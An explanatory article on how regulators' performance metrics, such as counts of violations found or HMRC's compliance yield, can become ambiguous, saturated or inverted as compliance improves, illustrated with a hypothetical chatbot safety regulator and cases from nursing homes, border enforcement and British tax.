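# How performance metrics for AI safety regulation change meaning as compliance improves

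## What do regulators measure, and what is a metric for an AI safety programme?

A regulator is a public body that makes companies and other organisations, called the regulated parties, obey a set of rules. For example, food agencies inspect slaughterhouses, labour inspectorates visit building sites, and financial authorities license banks. Legislatures, auditors and newspapers want to know whether a regulator does its job well, but they can't watch all of its work, so they ask for numbers such as inspections made, violations found, fines issued and accidents per year. Each is a performance measure, a defined quantity that people use to judge how well a programme works. A performance standard is the level or range that the measure should reach, such as at least 100 inspections a year.

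An AI safety programme is a public body's organised work to make AI developers or users meet safety duties, or to test their systems. Several American states, including California and New York, have passed transparency laws for developers of the most capable ("frontier") models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models. New York City has rules on the algorithms that employers use to screen job applicants. Some governments run testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which examine models but usually have no power to punish anyone. These programmes are young, and most knowledge about measuring a regulator comes from older fields like pollution, pensions and policing.

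### From resources to outcomes

Suppose a country sets up a Chatbot Safety Office whose work passes through the same stages as a real regulator's. It oversees 200 companies whose AI chatbots answer questions from the public. The law's main rule is that a company must test its chatbot for dangerous medical advice before each release and fix any faults it finds.

The Office starts with resources, say $4 million and 20 inspectors. *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016), a guide from the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, classifies resources such as people, buildings and computer systems as "inputs". One measure of inputs is the number of inspectors.

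The Office uses its inputs to produce outputs, the things a regulator does or makes itself, such as inspections, fines, test reports and guidance. The obvious measure is the number of inspections, and the Office carries out 100 in its first year. It oversees 200 companies, so its coverage (the share of regulated parties it inspects in a period) is 50%. Dividing cost by output measures efficiency. Britain's Food Standards Agency, for example, tracks its spending per animal inspected.

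The stages so far all happen inside the Office, which cannot repair chatbots. The next stage, compliance, is up to the companies. Its natural measure is the violation rate, the share of companies that break the rule, whether or not anyone notices. Suppose half the companies skip the tests or do them badly.

The final category is outcomes, the changes in the world that the regulator exists to bring about. Here that means fewer people taking a harmful dose or putting off seeing a doctor because a chatbot told them to. The Office might count hospital admissions that doctors trace to chatbot advice.

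Road safety is similar. In *Still the Poor Cousin*, an article on New Zealand's regulators, Ayto (2026) suggests measuring driver behaviour, such as speed and seat belt use, because it comes between what the regulator does (putting out speed cameras) and what the public wants (fewer deaths and serious injuries).

How much compliance matters in its own right depends on the rule. *Environmental Compliance and Enforcement Measurement* (Metzenbaum, 2015), which draws on a career in American environmental agencies, treats compliance mainly as a means to cleaner water or fewer spills, but also as an end, since people value lawfulness. A rule against fraud forbids the harm itself, so full compliance would mean no fraud. Under the Office's testing rule, however, a company could run every test the law demands and still release a dangerous chatbot because the tests were poor. Much of AI safety law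 similarly imposes duties to test, document and disclose, so a high compliance rate is weaker evidence that harm has been prevented than it would be for a law against fraud.

The number of violations found, which regulators often publish, spans more than one of these stages. A finding is a violation that the regulator has detected and recorded. The number of findings is partly an output, since there would be none without inspectors, and it partly reflects how companies behave. In the Office's first year, its inspectors visit 100 companies, of which 50 are breaking the rule, and they detect the violation at 40. The detection rate, which is the share of violations present at an inspection that the inspector finds, is therefore 80%. The Office knows that it made 100 inspections and 40 findings, but it does not know about the other ten violations, so it knows neither the violation rate nor its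 detection rate.

Incident reports have a similar gap. If the law also requires companies to report serious incidents, and they report 12 of the 30 that occur, the reporting rate is 40%, but the Office sees only the 12.

### Grading the company and grading the regulator

People use these numbers to assess which companies break the rule, how badly they break it, and whether the industry is improving. They also use them to judge the regulator, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

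Some regulators separate measures of their own performance from measures of outcomes. Britain's Pensions Regulator, one of the cases in the National Audit Office guide, publishes one list of indicators for its own performance and another for outcomes in the pensions industry. One outcome indicator concerns whether members of certain schemes receive the benefits their schemes promised. One performance target, under a priority called good governance of pension schemes, was for pension trustees to pass an average of 3,250 modules of the regulator's online training course per quarter, or 13,000 over the year. They passed 17,385, and the regulator marked the target green. The module count does not measure whether trustees who pass modules go on to govern well.

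Other regulators deliberately use one number for both purposes. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, has used the percentage of providers that fail a fundamental standard, and how long they go on failing it, as a sign of how well its own approach works. This makes sense if the Commission's purpose is to get care homes up to standard, because homes that stay below standard for years then count against it. But the percentage also depends on which homes the inspectors visit and how strict they are.

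The number of violations found has the same double use, but whether a higher number is better depends on what is being graded. The Office found 40 failures in 100 inspections, which is a poor result for the companies. Fewer would be better as a grade for the companies or for the Office's success in changing the industry, but more would be better as a grade for the inspectors' productivity. Readers of an annual report that lists "violations found: 40" under the heading of performance cannot tell which of these grades they are looking at.

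The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, objects to the productivity reading in particular. Its *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* (2018) argues that an inspectorate credited for the number of inspections, violations or sanctions has an incentive to keep compliance low, because low compliance keeps those numbers high. The toolkit recommends judging inspectorates by outcomes such as safety and health, with improvements in compliance as an intermediate step.

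Sparrow (2015), in *Measuring Performance in a Modern Police Organization*, says the problem starts earlier, when managers turn information into a performance indicator. They usually have to decide in advance whether the number should go up or down. Sparrow, a Harvard professor who studies policing and regulation, contrasts this with the cockpit of a Boeing 737, where the pilot has at least 50 types of information available and reads them in combination, and none of them is used to grade the pilot. Public agencies tend to pick a few numbers and decide which way each should move.

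A decision made in advance about whether a metric should rise or fall can later become wrong. When a new inspectorate is still learning how to inspect an industry where nearly everyone breaks the rules, more findings probably mean better oversight. Years later, when most of the industry complies, a rise in findings may mean that companies are complying less. An inversion occurs when a change in a metric that used to indicate better oversight comes to indicate worse oversight, or the reverse.

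### Why regulators count outputs

Output counts are easy to collect. The Office can add up the inspections in its own files in an afternoon. Sparrow notes that quantity is the easiest thing for any specialist unit to measure, such as cases closed, audits completed or hours of training delivered.

They are also timely. The Office can publish its inspection count in January, while the harm it exists to prevent may take years to show. British banks sold payment protection insurance to customers who did not need it or could not claim on it, and the full scale emerged only over time. Complaints were a poor guide to current selling because they could concern policies sold long before. *Measuring Performance*, a handbook from the International Association of Labour Inspection (IALI), lists this time lag among the reasons why inspectorates struggle to measure results. It also mentions data that other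 agencies keep private, and the difficulty of attribution, or working out how much of a fall in workplace injuries the inspectorate caused.

The third attraction, control, follows from attribution. A regulator decides how many inspections it makes but not whether companies behave. In *The Challenge of Regulatory Excellence* (2016), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that a violinist need not worry that the strings will move to avoid her fingers, whereas a regulator deals with company managers who think strategically and may try to evade it. He concludes that regulators only partly determine outcomes, however good they are. A manager at the regulator who must answer for a number therefore has a decent reason to prefer one that staff can deliver.

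Current practice fits this account. Starling Insights' *How Regulators Are Measuring Their Own Performance* (2026) summarises a survey by Paul Leavoy, an editor who covers regulators. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reported deciding 99% of applications for authorisation within the legal deadline. Australia's competition regulator aimed to decide about 80% of company acquisitions within 20 business days, and reported 91% in the first quarter of 2026. These figures matter a good deal to companies waiting for an answer, but they don't measure whether the regulators approved the right firms or mergers. Leavoy gives a political explanation, that publishing a target or a dashboard is an easy way to look disciplined when asking for more staff or powers is hard.

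### The case against stopping there

Coglianese has made the best-known argument against relying on outputs. *Building Better Compliance*, his essay in the Texas Law Review, reduces effective regulation to three steps: the government adopts and enforces rules, companies change their behaviour, and conditions in the world improve. Compliance links the first step to the last. He argues that regulators, journalists, policymakers and scholars tend to look only at the first step because it is easy to measure, a habit he calls "bean counting".

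Auditors have reached much the same view. The National Audit Office wrote in 2016 that regulators tend to report their activities and deliverables, which show relatively little about whether the intended outcomes are happening. In 2023 New Zealand's auditor-general, whom Ayto quotes, complained of reports that describe how busy public organisations have been instead of what they achieved.

A wetlands programme in Massachusetts, which Metzenbaum describes, shows how counting activity can mislead a regulator. The state compared aerial photographs from different years and found that 850 acres of wetland had disappeared in a decade, across 3,248 sites. About 80% of the loss was on land for which nobody held a permit. Yet the programme's staff spent 90% of their time reviewing permit applications and carrying out inspections, and they inspected mostly from the road, where they could not see the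 many violations further back. A count of permits and inspections would have shown a hard-working agency. The state learned that the work was in the wrong place only by measuring the outcome, acres of wetland.

Coglianese wants data on all three steps, not just outcomes, so that someone can check whether a change in the first produced a change in the others. Outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to regulation. American air has become much cleaner over the last fifty years, but many polluting industries moved abroad over the same period, so regulation doesn't account for all of the improvement. Outcomes can also get worse and still be better than they would have been without the regulator. Data on the middle step, compliance, helps diagnose why harm persists, as he explains in a shorter essay in The Regulatory Review, *Compliance is the Bridge to Better Regulatory Outcomes*. If few companies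 comply, the regulator needs better enforcement, but if they comply and the harm persists anyway, the rule needs rewriting.

According to the OECD's *Regulating for effectiveness*, fewer than half of its member countries build clear benchmarks and performance indicators into rules at the design stage. An agency that has to choose its measures afterwards will often use data it already has on file, which mostly measure outputs.

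### Forty findings, then ten

In its second annual report, the Chatbot Safety Office says the number of violations it found fell from 40 to 10. The drop could mean that companies are complying more or that the office is detecting fewer of their violations.

The minister responsible can cite the figure as evidence that companies have learned to test their chatbots, and a critic in the legislature can cite it as evidence that inspectors have become lenient. Coglianese gives the extreme case, in which a year with no enforcement actions is equally consistent with an industry that obeys every rule and with a "total free-for-all". A fall to ten is no easier to interpret. The Office counts its inspections, so it can say whether it made fewer, but it cannot look up the violation rate or the detection rate. If next year's budget depends on the number of enforcement actions, staff also have a reason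 to influence that number. This can set off Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded or punished by it.

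## Why can the same fall mean better compliance or weaker oversight?

The Chatbot Safety Office's fall from 40 findings to 10 can have several causes even if everyone at the Office and in the industry is honest. To see why, write the number of findings as a product:

F = N × c × v × d

Here F is the number of findings, N the number of regulated parties, c coverage, v the violation rate and d the detection rate. The Office's first-year figures give F = 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 40. The formula assumes that each company has at most one violation and, for now, that inspectors visit a typical mix of companies.

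Ten is a quarter of 40, so anything that divides the product by four will do. All of these second years end with ten findings:

| What happened in the second year | c | v | d | Companies breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies complied better | 50% | 12.5% | 80% | 25 |
| The Office made fewer inspections | 12.5% | 50% | 80% | 100 |
| Inspectors missed more violations | 50% | 50% | 20% | 100 |
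| Companies complied better and inspectors missed more | 50% | 25% | 40% | 50 |
| Companies complied worse, and the Office inspected less and missed more | 25% | 80% | 25% | 160 |

In the last row, findings fall by three quarters while the number of companies breaking the rule rises from 100 to 160.

The Office's inspection count settles part of this. If it made 100 visits again, its inspectors found a violation at 10% of them. That 10% is the violation rate times the detection rate, v × d. Any pair of rates that multiplies to 10% fits, such as a violation rate of 12.5% with a detection rate of 80%, or a violation rate of 50% with a detection rate of 20%, so the 10% figure alone can't determine either rate.

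A count of fines is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on the share of findings that the regulator decides to punish. *Nursing Homes*, a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers 63 homes with a history of serious problems. Sanctions against them fell between 2000 and 2005. The auditors thought the cause might be better care, a change in enforcement policy, or inspectors understating problems.

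### When inspections deter

So far the four factors have moved independently. In practice, companies that expect a visit tend to behave better, so coverage affects the violation rate.

Illegal border crossings, for example, usually go unobserved unless an agent catches the person in the act, whereas a robbery victim has a reason to call the police, as Whitley (2012) points out in *Five Methods for Measuring Unobserved Events*. US Customs and Border Protection counted apprehensions, and credited better operations when the number at its checkpoints rose and deterrence when it fell. Whitley, a former executive at the Department of Homeland Security, quotes a RAND study which concluded that such a measure "has limited value as a management tool".

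The agency's explanations sound like excuses, but both could be true at once. A small model shows how. Let the violation rate fall as coverage rises:

v = v₀ × e^(−k × c)

Here v₀ is the violation rate when nobody inspects, and k is how strongly companies respond to the chance of a visit. This invented example has 1,000 companies and d = 1, which means inspectors find every violation at the companies they visit. It also has v₀ = 40% and k = 4, so each extra percentage point of coverage cuts the violation rate by about 4% of its current level.

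| Coverage | Violation rate | Companies breaking the rule | Findings | Violations that inspectors never see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 10% | 27% | 268 | 27 | 241 |
| 25% | 15% | 147 | 37 | 110 |
| 50% | 5.4% | 54 | 27 | 27 |
| 100% | 0.7% | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Coverage of 10% and coverage of 50% both give about 27 findings, although five times as many companies break the rule at 10%. Someone who sees only the number of findings cannot tell a weak inspectorate from a strong one.

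Findings peak at an intermediate level of coverage. With d = 1, the count is F = N × v₀ × c × e^(−k × c), and its slope with respect to coverage is N × v₀ × e^(−k × c) × (1 − k × c). Findings therefore rise until c reaches 1/k and fall after that. With k = 4, the peak is at 25% coverage. Extra inspections catch a larger share of violations but also deter some, which leaves fewer to catch. Above 25% coverage, the deterrence outweighs the larger share caught.

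Suppose a regulator at 25% coverage, where findings peak, reports 37 findings one year and 27 the next. It may have cut coverage to 10%, in which case the number of companies breaking the rule rose from 147 to 268. Or it may have doubled coverage to 50%, in which case the number fell to 54. More findings go with stronger oversight below 25% coverage and with weaker oversight above it.

The United States once used something like this peak as a standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Border Security Metrics Between Ports of Entry*, from 2001 to 2004 the border authorities used a measure called "optimum deterrence", the level at which more border security would not significantly increase apprehensions or deterrence. In the model, apprehensions have stopped rising at 25% coverage, but more coverage would still deter many more companies. A regulator that stopped at 25% would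 leave 147 companies breaking the rule instead of 54.

This result depends on the model's assumptions. If companies hardly respond to inspections and k is below 1, the peak lies beyond 100% coverage, so the regulator never reaches it. If the violation rate were instead v₀ / (1 + k × c), it would still fall with every extra inspection, but more slowly, and findings would keep rising up to full coverage. For any curve, findings fall only where 1% more inspections reduce the violation rate by more than 1%. So more inspections can produce fewer findings without anyone cheating, but only if deterrence is strong. A regulator that attributes a fall in findings to deterrence should have some evidence that its inspections have that much effect.

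That evidence is hard to get because a violation that never happened leaves no record. Program Integrity Alliance's *Prioritizing Prevention* (2026), a paper on fraud against American public programmes, argues that preventing fraud is often much more effective than catching it afterwards, but that the effects of prevention are harder to quantify. RAND's *Measuring Illegal Border Crossing Between Ports of Entry* (2011) reports that the authorities need the total flow of attempted crossings to work out what share they prevent, by deterrence or by arrest, and that no compelling method of estimating that total existed at the time.

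### Dividing by the number of inspections

One fix is to divide findings by inspections. Since the number of inspections is N × c, this leaves v × d, the share of inspections that produce a finding. The fix works in the deterrence model, where the share falls steadily as compliance improves, from 27% at the lower coverage to 5.4% at the higher. A regulator that publishes its findings should publish the number of inspections alongside them.

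But the model assumed that inspectors detect every violation. In the industry where 5.4% of companies break the rule, inspectors would then report a finding at 5.4% of their visits. They would report the same percentage if 10.8% of companies broke the rule and inspectors detected only half of the violations.

American nursing homes come close to a natural test because the law keeps the share of homes inspected nearly constant. State agencies must inspect every home that takes money from Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, at least once every 15 months. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) reports that the share of homes where state inspectors found serious deficiencies fell from about 29% to about 16% between 1999 and January 2005. Fewer inspections can't explain much of that fall, so either care improved or inspectors missed more.

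Federal teams re-inspect some of the homes within two months of the state's visit, and GAO used their results to check on the state inspectors. An earlier report, GAO's *Nursing Home Quality*, had called the first part of the fall "potentially real" because federal and state inspectors disagreed less often than before. Then they began to disagree more:

| Period (approximate) | Homes where state inspectors found serious deficiencies | Re-inspections that found a serious deficiency the state had not | Sum | State share of the sum |
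|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2000 | 29% | 34% | 63% | 46% |
| 2000 to early 2002 | 20% | 22% | 42% | 48% |
| 2002 to January 2005 | 16% | 28% | 44% | 36% |

The first two columns of percentages are GAO's. Adding them gives an estimate of the violation rate, and dividing the state's figure by the sum gives an estimate of the detection rate. Both estimates are crude because one home can appear in both columns, some problems arose between the two visits, and federal teams re-inspected only a small fraction of homes. In the early years, the estimated violation rate fell by a third while the detection rate barely changed, so homes probably did improve. After that, the estimated violation rate stayed about the same while the state inspectors' figure kept falling, most likely because they missed more violations.

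The table also shows why fewer disagreements between federal and state inspectors need not mean that state inspectors have become more thorough. When fewer homes have serious problems, state inspectors have fewer to miss.

Other evidence fits a decline in detection. In 13 of 73 re-inspections in five large states whose figures had fallen sharply, federal teams judged that state inspectors had missed at least one serious deficiency. The Texas agency told GAO that it had many inexperienced inspectors who hesitated to cite actual harm, and officials in California said that confusion over what counted as actual harm had contributed to the decline. By the end of the period, California was finding serious deficiencies in about 6% of its homes and Connecticut in about 54%, a ninefold gap that is probably too large to reflect differences in quality alone. But the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services,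 the federal agency in charge, did not believe that understatement was getting worse, and California's health department contested some of the findings, as the Los Angeles Times (2006) reported.

Ten years later, the auditors faced the same problem with less evidence. GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* (2015) found that serious deficiencies per inspected home had fallen from 0.35 in 2005 to 0.21 in 2014, while consumer complaints per home had risen from 3.2 to 3.9. Some states had switched to an electronic inspection method that seemed to produce fewer serious citations, and the recession had left some agencies with smaller and less experienced staffs. The complaint figures were also inconclusive, because two states had changed how they recorded complaints and one had made complaining easier, for example by email. Federal officials also noticed that inspectors were spending more hours per inspection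 and finding less. They took this as a sign of inexperience, though the longer inspections could also have been more thorough. GAO concluded that it could not use the data to distinguish a change in quality from a change in measurement.

### Where the inspectors go

The formula so far assumes that inspectors visit a typical mix of companies, but most regulators try to target riskier ones. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 companies are risky, with a violation rate of 40%, and the other 800 are safer, with a rate of 5%. Overall, 120 companies (12%) break the rule. If inspectors catch every violation, 100 visits will find about 12 violations in a typical mix of companies and about 40 among risky ones. Targeting lets the regulator correct more than three times as many violations with the same number of visits.

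Targeting also changes what the share of inspections with a finding means. When a regulator switches from inspecting typical companies to inspecting risky ones, that share rises from 12% to 40% even if no company changes its behaviour. If risky companies and the rest also break the rule half as often that year, the overall violation rate drops from 12% to 6%, but the share of inspections with a finding still rises from 12% to 20%. A critic could read this as a collapse in compliance, although violations halved. Conversely, if a regulator stops targeting and visits a typical mix of companies, its share drops from 40% to 12% with no change in behaviour, and it may wrongly credit the industry with better compliance.

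In the formula, then, v is the violation rate among the companies that inspectors choose to visit, which may be far from the rate across the industry. Metzenbaum recommends recording the reason for each inspection, such as a complaint, a past problem or a random draw, and reporting it together with coverage. A regulator can then compare this year's complaint-driven inspections with last year's and use the random inspections to estimate compliance across the industry.

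### Inversion, ambiguity and saturation

These examples involve more than one kind of failure, and the remedies differ.

A fall in the nursing home figures is ambiguous because better care and poorer detection would both lower them. More information about the detection rate would help distinguish between the two causes.

In the deterrence model, findings fail as a metric by inverting, meaning that a rise is good news at 10% coverage and bad news at 50%. A metric that inverts is ambiguous to any reader who doesn't know which side of the peak the regulator is on, but a metric can also be ambiguous without inverting. If inspectors miss nothing, publishing coverage is enough to resolve the inversion, because anyone can then work out the violation rate.

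A metric is saturated when everyone scores so nearly alike that it can no longer distinguish between them. At full coverage in the model, 993 of the 1,000 companies have a clean record, so the most careful chatbot developer looks identical to one that barely meets the legal minimum. The yearly total also becomes uninformative. With about seven violations expected, the count would fall between 4 and 10 in roughly four years out of five by chance alone. Better inspections won't fix this, so the regulator needs a harder test or a different measure.

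Saturation is awkward for a regulator that has built its reputation on improvement. Sparrow warns that police departments that present falling crime as their success eventually run out of reductions, and that managers who keep demanding them start to do damage. He adds that the best crime control catches a new problem before it grows. A department that does this well never has a large problem to reduce and needs few arrests, so it looks unimpressive on the two measures police forces like best, falls in crime and volume of enforcement.

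### How indicators wear out

Public management researchers call the wider problem the performance paradox, which Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta described in 1994. It is a weak correlation between performance indicators and performance itself. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) explains that the paradox arises because indicators tend to become less informative with use, through four processes identified by Meyer and Gupta.

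In positive learning, people actually get better at the job, until the indicator saturates and no longer detects bad performance. If nearly every chatbot company learns to run the required tests, the pass rate approaches 100% and stays there.

Selection also has the same effect, because better performers replace poor ones. If the weakest chatbot companies leave the market, the average score rises and the differences between scores shrink, even if no remaining company has improved.

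Suppression occurs when people ignore real differences in performance. If the Office stopped grading the quality of each company's tests and recorded only whether the company had run any, good and bad testers would get the same mark. The scores would be saturated even though the companies still differed. Readers would not know whether the uniform scores reflected uniform quality or a measure too coarse to show the differences.

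In perverse learning, people game a measure by discovering which parts of their work are measured and concentrating on those. In Britain's National Health Service, the waiting time for an operation began only after the first hospital consultation, so hospitals could shorten it by postponing the consultation. Gaming makes a score ambiguous, because an improvement may or may not reflect better work. The score can even become inverted if the neglected parts of the job deteriorate while it improves. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a 1993 study of the inspectors general who audit American federal agencies, which found that as their numbers go up, their effectiveness may go down.

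The inversion in the deterrence model has a different cause from all four. Nobody in the model manipulates anything, and the count still responds strongly to what the regulator does, but it responds in the opposite direction once coverage passes the peak.

The paradox can also make good work look bad. Dutch police were solving a falling percentage of crimes, which suggested they were getting worse, yet over the same years they arrested more offenders and the courts punished more. Two researchers whom van Thiel and Leeuw cite attributed the discrepancy to changes in crime. Offences had become more violent, but the indicator counted serious and minor crimes alike. Police were also arresting more groups for a single offence, so each arrest cleared up fewer crimes on average. The researchers concluded that the indicator was flawed and needed replacing.

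### Is a fall in violations not the whole point?

One could object that regulators exist to reduce violations, so a fall in violations is success. Cathy Lanier, then chief of police in Washington, D.C., expressed this view in a remark quoted by Whitley: "Less crime is a measure of success."

She is right about the violation rate, v, and her argument applies equally to chatbots. A fall in v is good news however it comes about. But nobody at the Office observes v. The annual report contains F, which is usually much smaller than the number of violations and need not move with it. In the model, inspectors at 10% coverage record 27 of 268 violations. Similarly, the OECD notes that counts of investigations and prosecutions tend to understate fraud in benefit systems.

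The objection holds if the number of companies, the coverage, the detection rate and the way of choosing whom to inspect all stay the same, because findings can then fall only if violations do. Metzenbaum agrees that enforcement numbers should decline as compliance rises, but adds that observers also need other figures, such as the level of monitoring and the share of inspected facilities with high-priority violations. The OECD's *Outcome Performance Measures of Environmental Compliance Assurance*, a review of practice in ten countries, found that the usefulness of an outcome measure depends partly on whether people can analyse it together with the authority's resources and activities. So a regulator that wants credit for a fall in findings has to show that the other factors held steady. This is usually hardest to show for the detection rate, as in the nursing home example.

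Skipping this step is most dangerous when the numbers are low and nobody is worried, because F is close to zero whenever c or d is, whatever the value of v. In May 2000 a fireworks factory in the Dutch city of Enschede exploded and killed more than 20 people. Van Thiel and Leeuw recount that local and central government, the inspectorates and the fire department had all failed to supervise it properly. Nobody discovered the illegal activities on the site, and the authorities renewed its licence to operate in a residential area.

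## How do tax and workplace-safety regulators read a number that shrinks with success?

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, judges its enforcement work mainly by compliance yield, an estimate in pounds of the tax that the government would have lost if HMRC had not acted. HMRC (2026) put it at £50.2 billion for the tax year 2025–26. HMRC counts prevention as well as the underpaid tax that investigators recover, because a yield consisting only of recovered tax would behave like the Chatbot Safety Office's findings and fall whenever taxpayers made fewer mistakes.

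Some US states enforce workplace safety themselves, and the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) checks that they do so at least as effectively as it would. OSHA compares the number of violations that a state's inspectors find with a national average, and looks more closely at any state far above or below that average.

### What counts as compliance yield

HMRC's *The tax gap and compliance yield* (2021) and its later technical note (2025) describe five main components of compliance yield. "Upstream" means before the taxpayer gets anything wrong.

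| Component | What HMRC counts | 2019–20 (£bn) | 2024–25 (£bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash expected | Underpaid tax found in past returns, plus interest and penalties | 9.0 | 14.2 |
| Revenue loss prevented | False or mistaken repayment claims refused, and crime disrupted | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Future revenue benefit | Extra tax that people pay in later years because HMRC corrected them | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Upstream operational yield | Losses avoided through education, prompts and deterrence | 4.1 | 14.7 |
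| Upstream product and process yield | Losses avoided by closing loopholes and changing procedures | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 36.9 | 48.0 |

In one of HMRC's own examples, a company under-declares its profits and owes another £2 million in corporation tax for each of three years. HMRC recovers the £6 million, adds £1 million in interest and penalties, and records £7 million of cash expected. The company then installs a new accounting system and pays the right amount. HMRC counts this improvement as future revenue benefit, at £2 million a year for two more years, which brings the yield from the case to £11 million. If better software had prevented the mistake, the government would have received the same £2 million a year, and on time, but a yield that counted only past errors and their correction would have been zero.

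Upstream yield is meant to fix this. In another HMRC example, people filing tax returns were wrongly claiming an exemption from a National Insurance charge, which cost £20 million a year. HMRC added prompts to the online form. It assumes the prompts halve the errors, so it records £10 million of upstream operational yield in the year it introduces them and in each of the next two years.

To see what the credit does, treat the £20 million as the total value of the errors and suppose that investigators recover 40% of whatever errors people make. (The 40% is invented.)

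| | Errors made | Recovered by investigators | Upstream credit | Total yield | Tax still lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompts | £20m | £8m | – | £8m | £12m |
| Years 1 to 3 | £10m | £4m | £10m | £14m | £6m |
| Year 4 onwards | £10m | £4m | – | £4m | £6m |

Without the upstream credit, yield would halve in the first year, as would the tax lost. With the credit, yield rises by £6 million, exactly the fall in lost tax. But the credit expires after three years, and yield then drops to £4 million, less than before HMRC did anything, even though the prompts still work as well as ever. The credit therefore only delays the inversion, unless HMRC keeps finding new losses to prevent.

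Something like this has probably happened to future revenue benefit, which fell by nearly half between 2019–20 and 2024–25. HMRC says one reason is that it now deals with common errors before people file their returns, which leaves fewer people to correct afterwards, and that this component may not return to its old level. Prevention explains only part of the fall, because HMRC also carried out fewer investigations during the pandemic and the benefit from two exceptionally large cases declined over the period.

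### Prevented losses are estimates

The certainty of yield varies a great deal between components, and even within them. If a business claims a repayment of £250,000 and HMRC finds that £100,000 of it is not allowable, the loss prevented is known to be £100,000. Under the same component, HMRC recorded £82.2 million when it helped to shut down an overseas cigarette factory. It had to estimate that figure because no one can observe what the factory would have made, so it used the tax on one year's production and assumed that the factory ran at 60% efficiency.

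Upstream operational yield depends even more on such assumptions, because it often concerns people HMRC never contacted. The largest part comes from court cases. When HMRC wins a dispute over a tax arrangement, other taxpayers may abandon similar arrangements, and HMRC counts the tax they would otherwise have avoided. It attributed £8.2 billion of yield to this effect in 2025–26. TaxWatch, a British group that scrutinises the tax system, objects in *The best spent money in Whitehall?* (2026) that HMRC's method for measuring these future effects is unclear.

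The objection matters because upstream yield accounts for essentially all of the recent growth. It rose from £8.2 billion in 2019–20 to £19.5 billion in 2024–25, while the other three components together stayed at about £28.5 billion. In 2025–26 total yield rose again, but TaxWatch points out that cash expected fell to £12.1 billion and HMRC made 306,000 compliance checks, down from 333,000 the year before. A successful move towards prevention would produce figures like these, but so could a tax authority that was doing less and estimating more generously.

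National Audit Office's *Managing tax compliance following the pandemic* (2022) reports that HMRC's quality checks for 2021–22 found errors in 80 of 400 investigation cases. Most of the errors made yield too high, and the net overstatement was £59.7 million on cases worth £736 million, or 8%. HMRC corrected these errors but did not adjust its total yield, telling the auditors that it had not designed the sample for that purpose. The auditors tried to project the errors onto all cases, but the resulting range was too wide to be useful because HMRC had tested very few cases in some of the worst areas. Among claims worth between £10 million and £100 million, for instance, it had tested eight of 52, and three of the eight had large errors. The checks are therefore good evidence that HMRC overstated yield, but the 8% is not a reliable estimate of the overstatement across all cases.

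The auditors also criticised HMRC's assumption that it will never collect 10% of some of the tax it identifies. HMRC had not updated that figure since 2010, although tax debt more than doubled in real terms during the pandemic. They also criticised HMRC for counting only positive returns, so that if a change in procedure makes it easier to cheat, the loss is not subtracted from yield.

All 400 of those cases were investigations, and nobody independently tested the evidence behind upstream yield. About a third of the value of upstream operational estimates in 2021–22 relied on assumptions from desk research instead of an observed effect. Since 2023–24, HMRC's assurance team has examined a sample of upstream claims each year, and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, scrutinises the estimates for closed loopholes and changed procedures.

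### Setting yield beside the tax gap

Even an accurate yield figure cannot show how much tax HMRC fails to collect, so HMRC separately estimates the tax gap, the difference between the tax that people and companies should in theory pay and what they do pay. For value-added tax (VAT), HMRC calculates how much tax consumer spending should have produced and compares that with receipts. For most other taxes, it builds the estimate from its own records, and it lists random enquiries, which are investigations of randomly chosen taxpayers, among its main sources.

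The tax gap is the tax that remains unpaid after HMRC's work. Yield plus the tax gap is therefore a rough estimate of what would have gone unpaid if HMRC had done nothing. The first two columns of percentages below are HMRC's figures, as shares of all tax owed, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Tax year | Yield | Tax gap | Sum | Yield as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 4.1% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 38% |
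| 2013–14 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 11.6% | 39% |
| 2014–15 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 42% |
| 2017–18 | 4.8% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 48% |

Between 2012–13 and 2013–14 yield rose, but the tax gap rose too, and HMRC dealt with about the same share of a larger problem. Between 2014–15 and 2017–18 yield was flat while the tax gap fell by 1.6 percentage points, most likely because more people paid the right amount without HMRC having to intervene. Someone who judged HMRC by yield alone would conclude that enforcement improved in the first period and stagnated in the second.

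The sum is only a rough guide. HMRC warns that yield and the tax gap have no direct relationship in any single year. An investigation that ends this year may concern tax from several years ago. If criminals send in more fraudulent repayment claims and HMRC blocks them all, yield rises while the tax gap stays the same. HMRC accepts that a rise in revenue loss prevented can mean it is having to work harder just to keep the tax gap from growing.

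The first year of the pandemic showed that yield and the tax gap are only loosely connected. Yield fell from 5.5% of tax owed to 4.8%, as HMRC moved staff to emergency support schemes and closed 29% fewer cases, but the estimated tax gap stayed at 5.1%. National Audit Office staff noticed that HMRC had changed how it assigned some of the lost yield to different years. Without that change, the tax gap would have risen by 0.1 percentage points.

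HMRC also revises the tax gap every year, sometimes heavily. It first put the gap for 2022–23 at 4.8%, then raised the figure to 5.7% a year later and to 6.6% in June 2026, according to HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026). That 1.8-point revision is bigger than the whole fall between 2014–15 and 2017–18. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes HMRC's advice that tax gaps are "best used as a long-term indicator of compliance". The gap is hard to estimate partly because the data are thin. Small businesses account for 62% of the estimated gap, and TaxWatch notes that the small-business estimate is based on 337 tax returns from a population of more than 5 million.

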